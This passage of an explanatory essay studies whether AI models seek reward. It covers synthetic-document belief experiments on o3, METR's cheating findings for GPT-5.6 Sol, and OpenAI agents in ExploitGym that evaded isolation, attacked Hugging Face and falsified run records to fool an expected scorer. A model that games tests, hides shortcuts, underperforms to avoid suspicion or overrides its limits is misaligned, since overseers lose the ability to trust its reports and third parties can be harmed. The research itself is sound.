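1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader favours one style of code and OpenAI's leaders favour the opposite style. The documents did not describe how any AI model behaved.
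2. They trained a copy of the model on the documents, so that it would absorb these claims as facts.
3. They trained another copy on documents in which the preferences were the other way round.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used the style in question.

If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ the developer, the result is

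$$R(G \text{ wants } f,\ D \text{ wants not-}f) - R(G \text{ wants not-}f,\ D \text{ wants } f)$$

A positive figure means the model sided with the grader. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had no other strong reason to choose one.

The researchers changed both beliefs at once because changing only one gave misleading results. In an early trial, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned from documents that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leaders would support the law, and adopted the style to please them. Similarly, a model might copy the grader's style because it assumed that users wanted that style too.

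To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, another to please users and another to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome an existing lean towards the grader. This is plausible, but the result makes the method more trustworthy for comparing a model before and after training than for measuring how much it favours the grader overall.

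They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that developed its abilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided with the grader more. Their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less.

A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish the task only by using it. Several objectives would explain a broken promise, but they predict different results once the model's beliefs change:

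| | Belief: grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Belief: grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| aims to satisfy the grader | breaks the promise | keeps it |
| aims to satisfy the leaders | keeps it | breaks the promise |
| aims to finish whatever anyone wants | breaks the promise | breaks the promise |
| aims to keep its word whatever anyone wants | keeps it | keeps it |
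| **late version of o3** | broke it 87% of the time | broke it 9% of the time |
| **early version of o3** | broke it 40% of the time | broke it 24% of the time |

Of these four objectives, only satisfying the grader fits the late version. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it learned anything from the documents, perhaps because it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. None of the four fits the early version well by itself. It may have had a weak tendency to follow the grader, or several tendencies that determined its behavior on different occasions. The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

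The method works only if the documents' phrase "the OpenAI grader" connects with whatever the model uses to represent the process that scores it. Højmark and colleagues expect it to, because representing its grader, users and developer is useful to any capable model. The clear results for the late version support this expectation. If another model showed no gap, it might be indifferent to graders, or the documents might not have connected with the variable that guides its behavior.

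The researchers also tested models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks with an exploitable reward. These models had learned to edit the test files, which fits both a narrow trick and a general aim of satisfying the grader. Altering the models' beliefs about the grader's preferred code style helps to separate the two explanations, because a model that had learned only the trick would have no reason to use the quotation marks the grader prefers. On one of the style choices, training to exploit the tests raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The result for gpt-oss-120b is good evidence for a general aim, but Kimi K2.5 may have learned mostly a narrow trick.

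All the o3 results come from a single training run, and most come from short programming tasks. The researchers also did not test every party a model might follow, so a model that follows the grader over its users might still follow something else over the grader.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Outside such experiments, rival explanations are harder to rule out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems doing things their makers had not expected. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game that made it seem to have succeeded, much as Ring and Orseau's agents would use a delusion box. Because the accounts were chosen for being surprising, they show that such behaviour happens, but not how often.

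Evaluations give a better idea of frequency, provided that the evaluators can agree on what counts as doing the task. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts:

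| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count it as failure, as METR normally does | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. One reason is that, according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the set take 16 hours or more. The lowest and highest estimates also differ by a factor of over 20. Both use the same signal, a pass, but the lowest measures solving problems within the rules and the highest measures getting a passing result.

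The cheating could have several explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been aiming to pass. It may have been trying to solve the problem and not understood the rules to forbid what it did. Or it may have picked up a habit of looking for hidden tests, with no further aim. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, which gives some support to the idea that the model misunderstood the rules. One could test this by explicitly forbidding the shortcut. One could test for a habit by leaving hidden tests within reach in a task where they don't affect the result, since a model that was aiming to pass would have no reason to open them.

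A misunderstanding is unlikely to explain all of the model's misbehaviour. METR also noted, partly from incidents OpenAI had told it about, that the model sometimes concealed what it had done. A model that thought a shortcut was allowed would have had little reason to hide it.

### Agents that prepared for a check that didn't exist

The following month, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI let outside investigators study the agents' messages and written reasoning, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

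The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that would prove it had got in. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

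The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how a flag was obtained. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would review the record of each run and reject any flag not obtained through the specified flaw. They called such a scorer "causal".

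Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the check they expected. Some tried to make a flag appear to come from the specified flaw, and others tried to alter the records of their runs. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries, and all the falsified entries they found were small tests. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

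The check that the agents imagined resembles a causal theory of what counts as success, since it covers where the flag came from as well as whether it is correct. This is sensible, but a scorer can judge a flag's history only from a record, which an agent may be able to alter. The extra check would have lengthened the chain, much like the third person with an override button in Yudkowsky's example.

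The agents' behaviour counts against some candidate objectives:

- *Breaking in through the specified flaw.* Many agents were confident that their task was impossible and carried on anyway. Fooling the scorer would not have got them into the software.
- *Obtaining the flag.* They already had a way to produce flags and kept working.
- *Receiving a passing score.* This fits best, because it explains why they held back flags that they expected the scorer to reject. They were responding to the scorer they believed in rather than the real one.
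- *Helping the other agents.* Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would give the others useful information.

The last two objectives are hard to tell apart. Agents that had already seen their flag illegitimately thought the scorer would disqualify them, so they had little to lose by taking risks for the group. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought the group's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

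Experimenters could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the evaluation in a secure copy of the environment with different instructions. An agent convinced that the scorer checked only the flag would submit it immediately if it wanted a passing score, but would not consider the job done if it cared about breaking in. An agent convinced that its own run would not count would stop if it cared only about its own score, but might continue if it wanted to help the others.

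The investigation covered only agents that used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and the investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the records. They couldn't run new experiments on the main model involved, and they did not study how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants root-cause investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. The findings would help show whether the agents had acquired an interest in scores or responded to an unusual situation.

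### An end, a means or neither

Even if the agents were pursuing a passing score, they may have pursued it as a means to something else. A reader commenting on a Planned Obsolescence post suggested, as a simpler explanation of the incident, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that influencing the evaluator became a useful way to do so. This is reasonable if the agent thought the task could be done, but an agent that had judged the task impossible could only "complete" it by getting someone or something to accept it as complete, which is very close to aiming at the score.

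Højmark and colleagues distinguish a *terminal* reward-seeker, which treats the grader's approval as an end in itself, from an *instrumental* one, which seeks approval to protect another objective. An instrumental reward-seeker might, for example, try to score well so that its developers don't retrain it. Their experiments don't distinguish the two, because both follow the grader when it is evaluating them. A model might instead have no stable objective, and follow the grader in one setting and the user in another depending only on how the request is worded.

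These possibilities predict different behaviour if one changes what a score leads to, or changes the wording of a task and leaves everything else alone:

| | The grader still gives a score, but nothing depends on it | The same task in different words |
|---|---|---|
| the score is an end | keeps trying to score well | behaves the same |
| the score is a means | stops trying to score well | behaves the same |
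| no stable objective | may do either | behaves differently |

Some cases fit more than one row. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because it judged that a perfect score would look suspicious. The model was not simply trying to get the highest score. It may have wanted a score that would survive a later check, or it may have wanted to avoid the consequences of being caught. If it had been certain that the score was final and that nobody would look at it again, only the desire for a lasting score would have given it a reason to improve its answer.

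Looking inside a model can help show whether its representation of a grader affects what it does. Højmark and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic found such a representation in Claude Fable 5. When they suppressed its influence, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is stronger evidence of an effect on behavior than the model's remarks about graders, which may have little to do with its next action. But it doesn't show whether the model treats the grader's approval as an end or a means, because suppressing the representation would interfere with the pursuit of approval in either case.

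A model can behave differently in different settings and still have a stable objective. Højmark and colleagues allow that a model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation and graders in tasks that resemble its training. If it switched reliably, we could predict its behaviour from which kind of situation it took itself to be in. Its objective would be better described as unstable if its choices were reversed by small changes of wording that had no bearing on who was watching or what they wanted.

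These tests work only if the model believes what the experimenters tell it. When researchers stated the grader's and the user's preferences in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and chose the user's style. A model that read "nothing depends on this score" might also suspect a test. Training the model on documents to instill the belief avoids some of this suspicion, but Højmark and colleagues are unsure that it will keep working on models that can notice when someone has altered their beliefs.
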